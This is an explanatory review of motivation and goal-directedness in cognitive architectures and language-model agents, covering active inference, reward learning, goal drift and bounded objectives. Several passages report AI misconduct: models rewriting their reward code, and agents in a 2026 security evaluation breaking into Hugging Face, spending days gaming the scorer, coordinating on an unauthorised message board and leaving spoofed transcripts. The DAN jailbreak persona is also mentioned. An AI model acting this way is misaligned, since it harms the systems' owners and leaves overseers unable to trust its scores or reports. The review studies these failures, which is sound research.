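$$G(\pi)=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,P(o)\big]}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H(P(o\mid s))\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

*Q*(*o*|π) is what the agent predicts it will observe under policy π, and *P*(*o*) is what it prefers to observe. Risk measures how much the two differ. Ambiguity is how unpredictable the observation would be even if the agent knew the true state *s*.

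Suppose the runner is again 50% sure that her knee has healed. She can test it with a practice run, which gives the right answer two times in three, or with a scan, which is always right. Her preferences give good news a probability of 0.9. Both tests have a 50% chance of bringing good news, so both have a risk of 0.51. The run has an ambiguity of 0.64 and the scan has none, so she chooses the scan, which tells her more. Most reinforcement learning agents would need a separate curiosity bonus to make this choice.

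If she can also ask a friend who always says her knee is fine, she asks the friend instead, because the friend's answer has no ambiguity and a risk of only 0.11. A defender of the theory could reply that she should plan further ahead, because an injured knee will bring bad observations during the race. Another version defines preferences over states, such as a healed knee, instead of observations. This removes the friend's advantage but doesn't by itself make the scan better.

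Critics object that active inference only renames desire. The runner's own prediction of good news is 0.5, so she doesn't expect it with a probability of 0.9. The model requires both numbers, and the 0.9 functions as a desire. Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer largely accepted this in 2022. They argued that "belief" in these models is a mathematical term, and that the models contain parts that correspond to ordinary beliefs and desires. This is a good reply to the charge that active inference denies that desires exist, but it means abandoning the claim that active inference removes the division between belief and desire.

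Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley argued in 2021 that the theory's formula does not follow simply from extending free energy into the future. The extension they considered natural discourages exploration. If they are right, the theory's founders chose a formula that includes curiosity instead of deriving curiosity from something more basic. The theory might still be useful for putting curiosity and desire on one scale.

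Active inference differs from reward maximisation in one testable way. If an agent's preferences give food a probability of 0.9, a 90% chance of food has a risk of zero and certain food has a risk of 0.11. With no ambiguity in either case, the agent prefers the gamble, whereas an agent that maximises reward would take the certain food. However, a modeller could avoid this result by setting the preference for food close to 1.

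### Does the motivational part do any work?

All these models leave their designers a lot of freedom, though not always in the form of numbers.

| Model | Where goals come from | What a modeller can adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Clarion | Drives that support competing goals | Gains, baselines, curves and the training of each network |
| Psi | Urges, weighed against the chance of success | Target levels, and how urges affect arousal, resolution and switching |
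| LIDA | Feelings attached to what the agent perceives and remembers | The strength of each feeling and how it affects attention |
| Soar | A given task, and impasses in carrying it out | The rules the agent starts with |
| Active inference | Preferred observations | The preferences and the model of the world |

The modellers chose at least seven numbers for the stereotype simulation: two for the drive, three for the curve that sets control, one for bias and one for randomness in the network's answers. The human results they were trying to match were mainly eight error rates, so the match is weak evidence for this explanation over others. Removing the drive and giving both groups the same level of control would have eliminated the difference between the groups, but the modellers could have restored it by setting the groups' control levels directly to 0.60 and 0.53.

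Another Clarion simulation gives some evidence that the balance of drives matters. Agents with drives for food, reproduction and honor searched a grid for food and could contribute some of it to a common store. Those with a weaker food drive generally died sooner. When food was scarce, the drive settings made little difference, probably because every agent had to concentrate on eating to survive. But the simulation compared different mixtures of drives, so it doesn't show that agents need drives at all.

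A 2008 experiment with Soar came closer to testing this. Robert Marinier and John Laird found that an agent learned a maze faster when it received reward from its appraisals as well as at the end, compared with one that received reward only at the end. But appraisals provide feedback at every step, as reward shaping does, so the benefit may have come from more frequent reward rather than anything specific to emotion. An agent that received equally frequent reward for getting closer to the exit would have been a fairer comparison.

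Such comparisons should be easier in agents that attach a motivational part to a language model, because that part can be separate from the one that reasons. In 2025, Yiding Wang and colleagues presented one such agent, D2A, which tracks how well it has satisfied various desires. At each step, a language model proposes several activities and picks the one that best serves those desires. In a text-based simulation of daily life, D2A behaved more like a person than several other language-model agents did.

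Those agents also differed from D2A in how they planned, so the desires may not explain the result. Behaving like a person is different from being good at a task. To isolate the effect of the desires, an experimenter could keep the language model and its instructions the same but freeze the record of how satisfied each desire is, or shuffle the satisfaction levels between desires. If D2A then behaved just as plausibly, its success would have come from the language model's knowledge of how people spend their days.

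## Goal pursuit and motivation-like behaviour in language-model agents

Unlike D2A, most language-model agents have no separate record of desires that an experimenter could freeze or shuffle. They receive a task in words, then repeatedly act with tools and read the results. Researchers have to study such an agent's behaviour or internal activity to find out what it is pursuing and why.

### Where a language model's goals come from

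Some of an agent's goals come from instructions. A company might tell an agent to fix a bug without touching the files in one folder. Training also leaves the agent with dispositions, which are tendencies to act in certain ways whatever the instructions. For example, developers train models to be helpful and honest, and perhaps to keep their answers short. Finally, an agent forms subgoals as it works. Before it can fix the bug, it has to find it, which may require getting the company's tests running first.

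The same action can come from any of these sources. An agent might delete a failing test because it took the instruction "make the tests pass" literally, because training rewarded it for passing tests by any route, or because it formed the subgoal of removing an error message and lost track of why it was doing so. An experimenter could investigate the cause by rewording the instruction, comparing the agent with a copy trained differently, or giving it the same files in a new session.

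### Learning from reward without pursuing it

Many models learn from reward, but this does not by itself show that they want it. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, describe rewards as scores on a model's outputs that make the higher-scoring outputs more likely. Training does this by changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

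Suppose a model answers politely half the time, and only polite answers earn reward. After training, it might answer politely 95% of the time. The model doesn't need to represent the reward for this to happen, and it will stay polite in later use, when no reward follows. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward is therefore better understood as something that shapes an agent than as the agent's target. The model-free rat that kept pressing for spoiled food had likewise learned from reward without pursuing anything it still wanted.

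An agent may learn a different goal from the one its designer rewarded. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent trained on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, so the reward could not determine which one the agent would learn to pursue.

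Reward can still become a model's goal. If a model can work out how its answers are scored, aiming for a high score may work well on every task, including those with faulty scoring. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment in which Carson Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks where they could get the reward without doing the work. The models then occasionally rewrote a mock-up of the code that computed their reward. An agent whose goal was reward would do this, but so might one that had only learned a general tendency to exploit faulty scoring.

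### Does an agent do as well as it could?

A model that fails at a task may not be able to do it, or may not be using the abilities it has. To separate the two, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's performance with what its measured abilities predict:

$$GD=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{able}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

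Each *R* is a total reward: the one the model earned, the one it would earn by choosing at random, and the one it would earn by making full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model builds a tower of 17.1 cm. Its goal-directedness is (17.1 − 15)/(18 − 15), or 0.7. A model whose abilities allowed only 17.1 cm would score 1 for the same tower.

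In this task, the model wasn't given the blocks' heights and could only take noisy measurements, with a typical error of 10%. If two blocks are 9 cm and 9.5 cm tall, a single measurement of each puts them in the wrong order about 35% of the time. Averaging ten measurements of each reduces this to about 11%. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model just to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well while building.

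In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or build the towers while some of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted it. The eight models came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and each did every task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

Most models were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure more, and continued without doing so. Fewer measurements can be enough for building, because a small error matters only if it changes which blocks the model picks. But most models built worse towers than they could have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

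The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly general property of a model. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it did not reach its predicted performance.

The score measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, so a model whose training had inclined it to finish quickly would score badly even if it pursued speed with great determination. The results are also out of date. Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models because those often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. The method should still work on newer models, as long as the tasks are hard enough for effort to matter.

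### A grid and a useless key

An agent may also fail because it misunderstands its situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, was given a text map of a grid and asked to walk to a goal square one step at a time. The 300 grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

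On open floors, every step the model took was on a shortest route, compared with 67% of its steps in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just relying on a preference for certain directions.

In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first, which it did successfully every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong steps were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time, which is a clear bias if it would otherwise have chosen each route equally often. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress from text about games.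 If so, training gave it something like a goal that was not in its instructions.

To find out how the model represented its position, researchers trained probes, small networks that try to read information from a model's internal activity. Before the model began to reason, a probe correctly identified the contents of a given square about 75% of the time. It placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but was poor at locating walls.

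They then compared the model's steps with the blurred map that the probe had recovered. On average, about 58% of the steps that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on this map. These mistakes may therefore come from a poor picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some matches must be accidental, though, because there are only four possible steps and often more than one leads towards a given square.

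Reasoning seemed to change what the model's activity contained. After the model reasoned, the score of the probe for squares fell to 60%, while another probe's score for predicting the next step rose from 42% to 66%. Plans of five or more steps were easier to read before reasoning than after. But a probe can read information that the model doesn't use. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's activity to change where it represented the goal or the agent, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. So there is good evidence that the model represents the goal's location, but weaker evidence of how that representation guides its steps, and all of it comes from a single model.

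### Goal drift

A model that pursues a goal well at first may lose it during a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four models as managers of a simulated investment fund. In one version, the instructions told the model to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news articles and emails that pushed it towards profit but contained no instruction to change its goal. Another version swapped the two goals.

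The drift score is the fall, under pressure, in the share of its budget that a model invests in line with its goal. A model that invests 80% this way when left alone and 60% under pressure has a score of 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for those told to make a profit. Adding that this was the model's "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift. Some of the drift may therefore have been reasonable, since a human manager might also reconsider after repeated emails from unhappy clients.

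Messages caused the most drift when they appealed to values the models had learned in training. An email saying that the model could help pension funds by pursuing profit caused more drift than one that bluntly demanded that it pursue profit. In the pension-fund case, the model's trained disposition to be helpful competed with the instruction.

Arike and colleagues also tested whether models would keep pursuing a subgoal when they should have moved on to the final goal. They told the models to make money until the fund reached a certain size, and then to cut emissions. Although the instructions stated the final goal strongly, most models failed to switch completely to cutting emissions, and the failure was worse the longer they had spent making money. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds, although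 in the hardest condition it kept a few that it should have sold. The other models were also worse at selling old shares than at buying the right new ones.

Arike and colleagues tested whether models drifted simply because the instructions were too far back in the text. They replaced the money-making phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token (a word or part of one), and the models drifted much less. In another test, they replaced the model's own earlier replies with random strings. The more of these a model had in its history, the more it drifted, which suggests that models tend to continue whatever pattern they find there, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

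All four models are now old, and newer ones do better on the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that most of the recent models it tested resist this kind of pressure. But many drifted, and did not recover, when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted. This finding supports the idea that models copy patterns from their history. It also matters in practice because agents often continue work that another agent began.

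Like an animal with a habit, a drifting agent keeps doing something after the reason for it has gone. But the agent's weights haven't changed, so starting a new conversation removes the drift, whereas a rat's habit lasts from one day to the next.

### Do stored reasons control the action?

Many agents keep written records of their reasons, memories and commitments, but an agent may write "I promised to wait for approval" and then act without waiting. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, tested whether actions depend on such records. At each step, the agent chose one of a few responses, such as option A, option B, vetoing the action or recalling an earlier commitment. Jia changed the reason, memory or veto that should determine the choice and checked whether the choice changed too. Changing only an irrelevant detail should leave the choice the same.

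Qwen2.5-32B chose correctly 99.8% of the time with the full record, but only 3.7% of the time when the deciding entry was completely removed. A milder test that removed less reduced accuracy by an average of only 4 percentage points across four models, presumably because they could still work out the answer from the rest of the record.

Jia also tested two newer models, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-Max. Both chose correctly every time when they saw only the deciding entry. However, that entry contained the code of the correct action, so the result shows that the models can follow an instruction in the record, not that they can weigh a reason. When Jia swapped in an entry from a different case, GPT-5.4 mini followed it 96% of the time and Qwen3-Max 53%. A simple check that the entry belonged to the current case reduced both rates to about 3%.

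A more realistic test asked six models to find the file that needed fixing for each of 300 bug reports. A score for how closely a model's choices followed its record helped predict whether it would find the right file. For a randomly chosen success and failure, the prediction ranked the success higher 93.5% of the time with this score and 87.3% without it. Jia does not claim that the models are agents in a deeper sense, or that their written reasoning causes what they do.

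### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives rare evidence about what much more capable agents pursue in a situation not designed to test their motives. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour.

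Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that the agents found within four hours a way to cheat on the whole evaluation. They then spent days trying to get the scorer, the program that graded them, to accept their cheats. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately shared an unauthorised message board. METR concluded that the main motive for the attack seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked rather than stealing the answers.

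Understanding the scorer was clearly a subgoal. The larger goal is likely to have been a high score, since an agent that wanted to solve the tasks as intended would have had little use for a cheat. But this doesn't show that training had made high scores a goal in themselves. The agents may have interpreted their instructions as a request for a high score, or picked up the aim from one another on the message board, much as models pick up goal drift from an earlier agent's work.

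The agents' written accounts of their reasons are also imperfect evidence. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Not every agent joined in. An online discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, quotes one that refused because it considered another agent's actions malicious.

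### Asking models how motivated they are

Researchers can also study a model's motivation by asking the model about it. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. All five models were already old when the study came out.

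The ratings were stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 when a model rated the same tasks twice. Coding tasks tended to get high ratings, and repetitive ones, such as counting from one to a billion, low ratings. The ratings also predicted which task a model chose when, in separate sessions, it had to pick one of two and then do it. When a model was offered the same pair twice and picked the same task both times, it had rated that task an average of 12 points higher than the other.

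The correlation between ratings and performance ranged from 0.33 to 0.41, depending on when and how Nahum and colleagues asked for the rating, and was highest for ratings given after the task. The ratings therefore accounted for 11% to 17% of the variation in performance. Another language model judged the quality of the work, so the scores may partly reflect that model's biases. Difficulty could also explain the link. No model can count to a billion in one answer, so a model's low rating for this task may reflect its inability to do it, which would also explain its poor performance.

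Nahum and colleagues then added a sentence before the task. In some prompts it promised the model $1,000 for success, and in others it said that trying hard was pointless. Discouraging sentences lowered the ratings more than encouraging ones raised them. Discouragement also made every model's answers shorter and worse, while encouragement improved only some models' answers. Everitt and colleagues found a similar pattern with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

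When Nahum and colleagues attached a threat of punishment to one of two tasks, the models became more likely to choose that task. Someone who wanted to avoid punishment would probably choose the other one, unless she thought she would be punished for not doing the threatened task. The models may have treated the threat as a sign that the task was important.

Choices between tasks cover a small part of what a model might prefer. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of possible outcomes. Larger models were more consistent and less often preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, so a single scale of value fitted their choices better. Bowling and colleagues make the absence of such cycles one of their conditions for representing a goal by reward. But the questions were hypothetical, whereas Nahum and colleagues' models had to do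 the task they chose. Consistent answers to hypothetical questions don't show that a model would act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

### Imitation of text as a rival explanation

Imitation could explain these ratings, just as it could explain some of the biased arguments that models produce. People have written a lot about which tasks are dull and how a bonus affects them, so a model could give the same ratings by predicting what a person would say. Models can infer motives well enough to do this. *MOTIVEBENCH* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested models on why people act as they do and what they are likely to do next, and GPT-4o scored highest, at 81%.

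Schulz and Scheuber call this the extrapolation explanation. They audited 43 studies that described a machine in psychiatric terms, such as anxious or addicted, or produced a comparable state in one. None of the studies of machines trained on text included a test that ruled out extrapolation. The problem didn't arise in nine of the 43, because the machine had never learned from text or every condition used the same input. Language models coded the studies, with the original text supporting each rating. Two models from different developers agreed on how to classify 41 of the studies.

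Schulz and Scheuber propose a way to test for extrapolation. Before an experiment, researchers ask models from other developers to predict how a person would respond. If the predictions match the tested model's responses, the experiment can't distinguish a real state from a continuation of familiar text. They applied this to a study in which GPT-4's scores on an anxiety questionnaire had risen after it read about traumatic events and fallen after it read a relaxation exercise. Three models from other developers correctly predicted the direction and size of both changes.

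A successful prediction makes the result uninformative, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks the state, because a model that had it might answer in the same way. Nobody appears to have run this test on Nahum and colleagues' results, but other models would probably predict that coding gets a higher rating than counting to a billion.

Nahum and colleagues could reply that they claim only that models behave as if they have motivation. If a rating predicts which task a model will choose, it is useful whatever produces it. This is a fair defence of ratings as a tool for prediction, but it gives no reason to think that the process behind them resembles human motivation, or that the model would respond as a person would to a situation that people haven't written about.

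### Emotion-like states inside a model

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by changing a model's internal activity instead of its input. For example, they can compare its activity when it reads texts about fear and when it reads neutral texts. The difference gives a "steering vector", a fixed pattern they can add to the model's activity later. If the model then behaves differently on the same input, the input can't explain the change.

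Schulz and Scheuber cite studies in which such changes altered a model's choices but left its skills intact. A motivational state should have this effect, since hunger changes what a rat chooses but not what it knows about levers. However, the pattern comes from texts about fear, so it might represent a frightened character rather than a state of the model's own. Training by reward can also strengthen a character a model has learned from text. When developers rewarded one reasoning model for giving bad advice, DAN, a persona users had invented to get models to ignore their safety rules, appeared more often in its reasoning.

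To test whether a change in an altered model comes from playing a character, researchers can tell an unaltered copy to play that character. If the copy doesn't show the change, playing a character probably isn't the explanation. Researchers can also find the internal feature that represents the character, remove it and see whether the change remains.

### A devaluation test for a language model

A model's state is harder to explain as imitation if it results from the model's own actions and nothing in the model's input describes it. In a study by Schulz and Scheuber, pairs of identical small language models took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one model in each pair received rewards that depended on its actions. They report that in all 16 pairs, this model later learned a new task faster than the other. They have not yet checked whether describing this history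 to an untrained copy would have the same effect.

They also propose, but have not run, a version of outcome devaluation. Two identical copies of an agent would learn by reward to answer one signal with "left", which earns copper tokens, and another with "right", which earns silver ones. One copy would train briefly and the other for a long time. The experimenters would then make copper worthless, either by saying so or by setting its reward to zero, unannounced, in a separate phase. They would then test, without feedback, whether each copy still answers "left".

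Telling the agent that an outcome has lost its value is the weaker method, since a model may stop simply because it is good at following instructions. A separate phase requires the agent to combine two things it learned at different times, as Adams and Dickinson's rats did. But if that phase involves more training, the training could change the answer directly. A useful control would be a copy of the agent for which silver lost its value instead.

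Schulz and Scheuber designed the test to find out why an agent might keep answering "left". It would compare the two explanations of compulsive behaviour that de Wit and colleagues considered, strong habits and weak goal-directed control. The experimenters would ask the agent which tokens each answer earns, and would also block the pathway in its network that leads directly from the signal to the answer.

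| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The agent stops answering "left" | Its answer depended on what copper was worth to it |
| Only the long-trained copy continues, it knows which tokens it earns, and blocking the pathway makes it stop | Its habit was too strong |
| Both copies continue, they know little about which tokens they earn, and blocking the pathway doesn't help | Their goal-directed control was weak |
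| An untrained copy that has only read a description of the training behaves the same way | Imitation could explain the behaviour |

Blocking the pathway is the most informative part because other models could not predict the effect of changing the agent's network in this way. They might well predict its behaviour from text, since textbooks describe how long training produces habits. However, experimenters would first have to find separate pathways for habits and goals, which a language model may not have. Even a clear result would show only that one of the explanations is enough to produce the behaviour in that agent, not that it causes the behaviour in patients.

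The same design could help to show whether an agent is pursuing reward or acting on a disposition that past rewards trained into it. An agent that stops trying to fool a scorer once it knows that scores no longer count was pursuing the score, while the behaviour of one that carries on is closer to a habit.

### Whose goals are they?

Some people would object that none of this involves the agent's own goals, because a language model only carries out its users' goals. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues argued in 2025 that large models are better understood as cultural and social technologies, like print or markets, than as agents. On this view, an agent that books a flight does not itself want to book it.

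One reply is that where a goal came from doesn't settle whether an agent has it. An employee may take on a goal only because her manager asked her to, but it still guides what she does. If a goal is a representation that steers behaviour towards an outcome, a model can get one from a prompt. Arike and colleagues take a similar position from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that it makes sense to treat a complex system as having goals if doing so helps predict its behaviour.

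Some of the behaviour is also hard to explain by users' goals. Nobody asked GPT-OSS-20B to collect useless keys, and it is hard to see whose goal the agents were serving when they broke into Hugging Face. A defender of the objection could call these malfunctions, like a faulty thermostat overheating a house. That might explain the key collecting, but a thermostat doesn't spend days trying to find out how its temperature is checked. Describing such behaviour without mentioning a goal would make it harder to predict what the agent will do next.

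This reply has limits, because the same behaviour can fit several goals. Arghal and colleagues cite an argument by Rajcic and Søgaard that behavioural tests work poorly when a goal is vague or several agents are involved, and both may have been true of the Hugging Face incident. The objection also still has some force if an agent's own goals must be generated from its own motivations, as Luck and d'Inverno require of an autonomous agent. A thirsty rat needs water whether or not anyone has told it to drink. No experiment described here shows that a language model has a similar need that would give it a reason to keep a goal after its user had withdrawn it. The fund managers that held on to their old shares did keep an outdated goal, but probably because they were repeating what they had done before.

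## Choices in designing the motives of artificial agents

A language model may have no need like thirst, but designers can give an artificial agent something similar, as in the Clarion and Psi architectures. Designers then have to decide what the agent should want, how much of it is enough and who may change it. Findings about people and animals help more with some of these decisions than with others.

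### Separating evaluation from prediction

A rat that stops pressing a lever for spoiled food still knows what the lever does, but it now values the food less. An artificial agent can adjust its behavior in the same way if one part of it predicts outcomes and another evaluates them. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes such an agent.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes the design. Suppose an office robot with a battery at 30% has to take a parcel to the far end of a building. It would go through roughly these steps:

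1. A "configurator" sets up the other modules for the task, for example so that perception picks out doors and room numbers.
2. The perception module estimates the current state of the world.
3. The "actor" proposes a sequence of actions, such as going straight to the far end.
4. The world model predicts where those actions would lead.
5. The cost module calculates how much "discomfort" the predicted states would bring. One part, the intrinsic cost, covers immediate discomfort, such as damage or breaking a hard-coded rule. It is built in and cannot learn. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost.
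6. The actor changes the sequence to reduce the total cost and carries out the first action. Then the robot starts again.

Delivering the parcel first might cause no discomfort within the few minutes the robot simulates. But the robot would end up far from its charger with a nearly flat battery, so the critic predicts a later cost of 5. Recharging first makes the parcel late, which has a task cost of 2, and the critic predicts no later cost. The robot therefore recharges first.

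LeCun wants every module to be differentiable so that the robot can calculate how a small change in an action would change the cost. It could then improve a plan step by step instead of trying many alternatives. Longer tasks need plans at several levels. A cook making crêpes first plans to mix the ingredients and fry the batter, and each of these becomes a subgoal for planning the hand movements.

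VentureBeat compares the intrinsic costs to hunger, thirst, pain and fear. Making these costs unchangeable has an advantage, because an agent that could change them might learn to tolerate a low battery instead of recharging.

So far, researchers have mostly built the predictive half of LeCun's design, a world model that predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and leaves out irrelevant details, such as the exact position of the leaves beside a road. Meta has since trained several models of this kind. In 2025, Mahmoud Assran and colleagues used one, V-JEPA 2, to control robot arms. It had learned from over a million hours of internet video, and after further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could pick up and move objects in laboratories it had never seen. Its cost was the distance between the predicted state and a picture of the goal, which a person supplied. The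 system had no intrinsic cost or critic, so its success is evidence for planning with a world model but doesn't test LeCun's ideas about motivation. Meta AI acknowledged in 2022 that how to train the critic and the configurator was still undecided.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the human brain in a similar way. In a series of essays from 2022, he argues that about 96% of it by volume, including the cortex, starts out with no useful knowledge and learns during life. In his account, a mostly innate "steering subsystem" in the hypothalamus and brainstem evaluates things as good or bad and trains the rest. Since this subsystem can't interpret thoughts directly, small learned predictors translate them into signals it can use, such as a prediction that a plan will lead to a salty taste.

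On Byrnes's account of the salt experiment, the rats' predictor had learned that the lever meant salt, and the innate part evaluated that prediction differently once their sodium fell. LeCun's design could do the same if its intrinsic cost depended on the body's sodium. But a critic that had learned only that the lever leads to discomfort would still predict discomfort, much like a stored model-free value. To predict anything else, it would need the sodium level as an input and experience of what happens when that level is low.

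Both designs have trouble linking a fixed signal to concepts that the agent learns later. A designer can easily connect a penalty to a battery gauge, but it is harder to penalize a robot for frightening people. The robot's world model may come to represent fear, but nobody knows in advance which pattern of activity to connect the penalty to. The designer could connect it to a scream detector and hope that the critic learns what leads to screams, though the robot might then learn to avoid places where it can hear people. Alternatively, the designer could train a detector on the finished world model, but a trained detector can make mistakes in new situations, and the evaluator is then no longer fixed.

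Byrnes argued in 2023 that LeCun's proposal leaves this problem unsolved, but his own account doesn't solve it either. Salt eventually reaches the tongue and corrects the brain's prediction of a salty taste, but no sense organ detects that a friend is pleased. In 2024, Byrnes offered only what he called a sketch of how social instincts might work.

The animal evidence supports separating the prediction of an outcome from its evaluation, because in rats one can change without the other. It gives weaker support for an evaluator that never learns, because rats in Balleine's experiments had to eat a food while hungry before hunger changed how hard they worked for it. People evidently come to care about things no sense organ detects, so the linking problem has a solution, but nobody yet knows how to copy it.

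### Objectives that can be satisfied

An agent that wants as much as possible of something always has a reason to get more, whereas one that wants to keep a quantity near a set point can have enough. Suppose an agent has 6 units each of food and water and can add up to 8 more units, divided between them as it likes. Three ways of scoring the result lead to different choices, especially if the agent can add up to 20 units instead of 8.

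| Score to maximise | Food and water after adding up to 8 | After adding up to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × food + water | 14 and 6 | 26 and 6 |
| log(food) + log(water) | 10 and 10 | 16 and 16 |
| −(food − 10)² − (water − 10)² | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10, with 12 units unused |

The first agent puts everything into food because it always values a unit of food slightly more than a unit of water. The second has diminishing returns, so it balances the two. Both use everything they can get, whereas the third eventually stops using more.

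*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, an essay by Roland Pihlakas, argues for goals of the third kind. Too much food or warmth harms an animal, as does too little, and an agent with several bounded needs has less reason to go to extremes for any one. In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) turned these ideas into eight test environments, which also include diminishing returns and shared resources. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from economics and recommend replacing optimisation with "satisficing", accepting an outcome that is good enough.

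In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can follow such goals when the task is stated plainly. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each did ten runs of 100 steps on several tasks. In one task, the model had to keep a quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. At each step it received the current level and a reward that fell as the quantity moved away from the target in either direction. Both models mostly managed this with one quantity, but with two independent quantities they often began well and then let one run far past its target.

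In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini began increasing its consumption of one resource at step 31. It consumed 15 units, then 20, then 25, and with a few interruptions reached 325 by step 99. The quantity should have stayed near 100, but it ended more than 10,000 above that. In another task, the models had ten units to divide at each step between two goals with diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten to the first goal from step 11 onwards and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint that balance was necessary improved performance, but some runs still failed.

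Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these runs to illustrate the failures and don't report how often each kind occurred. One explanation they suggest is that training may combine different rewards linearly, as in the first row of the table, which would favour pursuing one goal alone. Another is that the models may increasingly continue the pattern of their own recent actions. The run that went from 15 to 20 to 25 looks like the continuation of a number sequence, and goal drift seems to arise partly in this way. This tendency doesn't by itself explain why the runaway consumption appeared with two quantities but not with one.

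The model needs only the current levels for the task, so an experimenter could test the copying explanation by deleting its earlier actions at each step. If consumption then stopped growing out of control, the model had been copying those actions. Either way, the runs don't show that the models wanted unlimited amounts of anything, but they do show that describing a goal as bounded doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour, at least in two models that are now old.

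Newer tests are closer to practical uses. In *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026), five language models use a heater and a fan to follow a changing temperature target for about six hours. In some versions, the prompt describes competing penalties in ordinary language. The two best models, Qwen-3 14B and GPT-4o, could also use a simulator to check a plan ten minutes ahead. A forecast might prevent some runaway behaviour, but the models in *BioBlue* received the results after every step and still continued. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), which concerns ecological decisions, warns that a model may choose differently under a quota, a threat to decommission it or an instruction to treat one measure as the sole objective. A user who gave that last instruction would be replacing a balanced set of goals with a single open-ended goal.

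Even an agent that reliably pursues a bounded goal may take extreme precautions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point in 2014 about an AI that wants exactly a million paperclips. It can never be completely sure that it has counted correctly, so it always has a reason to count again, and the goal sets no limit on how much effort it could spend checking.

Suppose an agent loses 100 points if its battery leaves the safe range, and the chance of this is 1%. A second charger would reduce the chance to 0.1%, which saves 0.9 points on average. If the agent's scoring has no penalty for adding chargers, it adds a second one, then a third and a fourth for smaller gains. If each added charger loses it 2 points, it adds none. The designer therefore has to include the resources that precautions use in the scoring, as well as set a target. A time limit also helps, because an agent that must keep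 its battery charged until six o'clock has less to protect than one that must do so forever.

Another option is satisficing, in which the agent accepts any plan with at least, for example, a 99% chance of success. This allows moderate plans but does not rule out extreme ones, since a plan with a 99.99% chance also passes, even if it involves filling the building with chargers. It is also unclear how an agent should plan with such goals. Abel and Ho list satisficing among the forms of goal that can express more than a Markov reward, but say its computational advantages are unknown.

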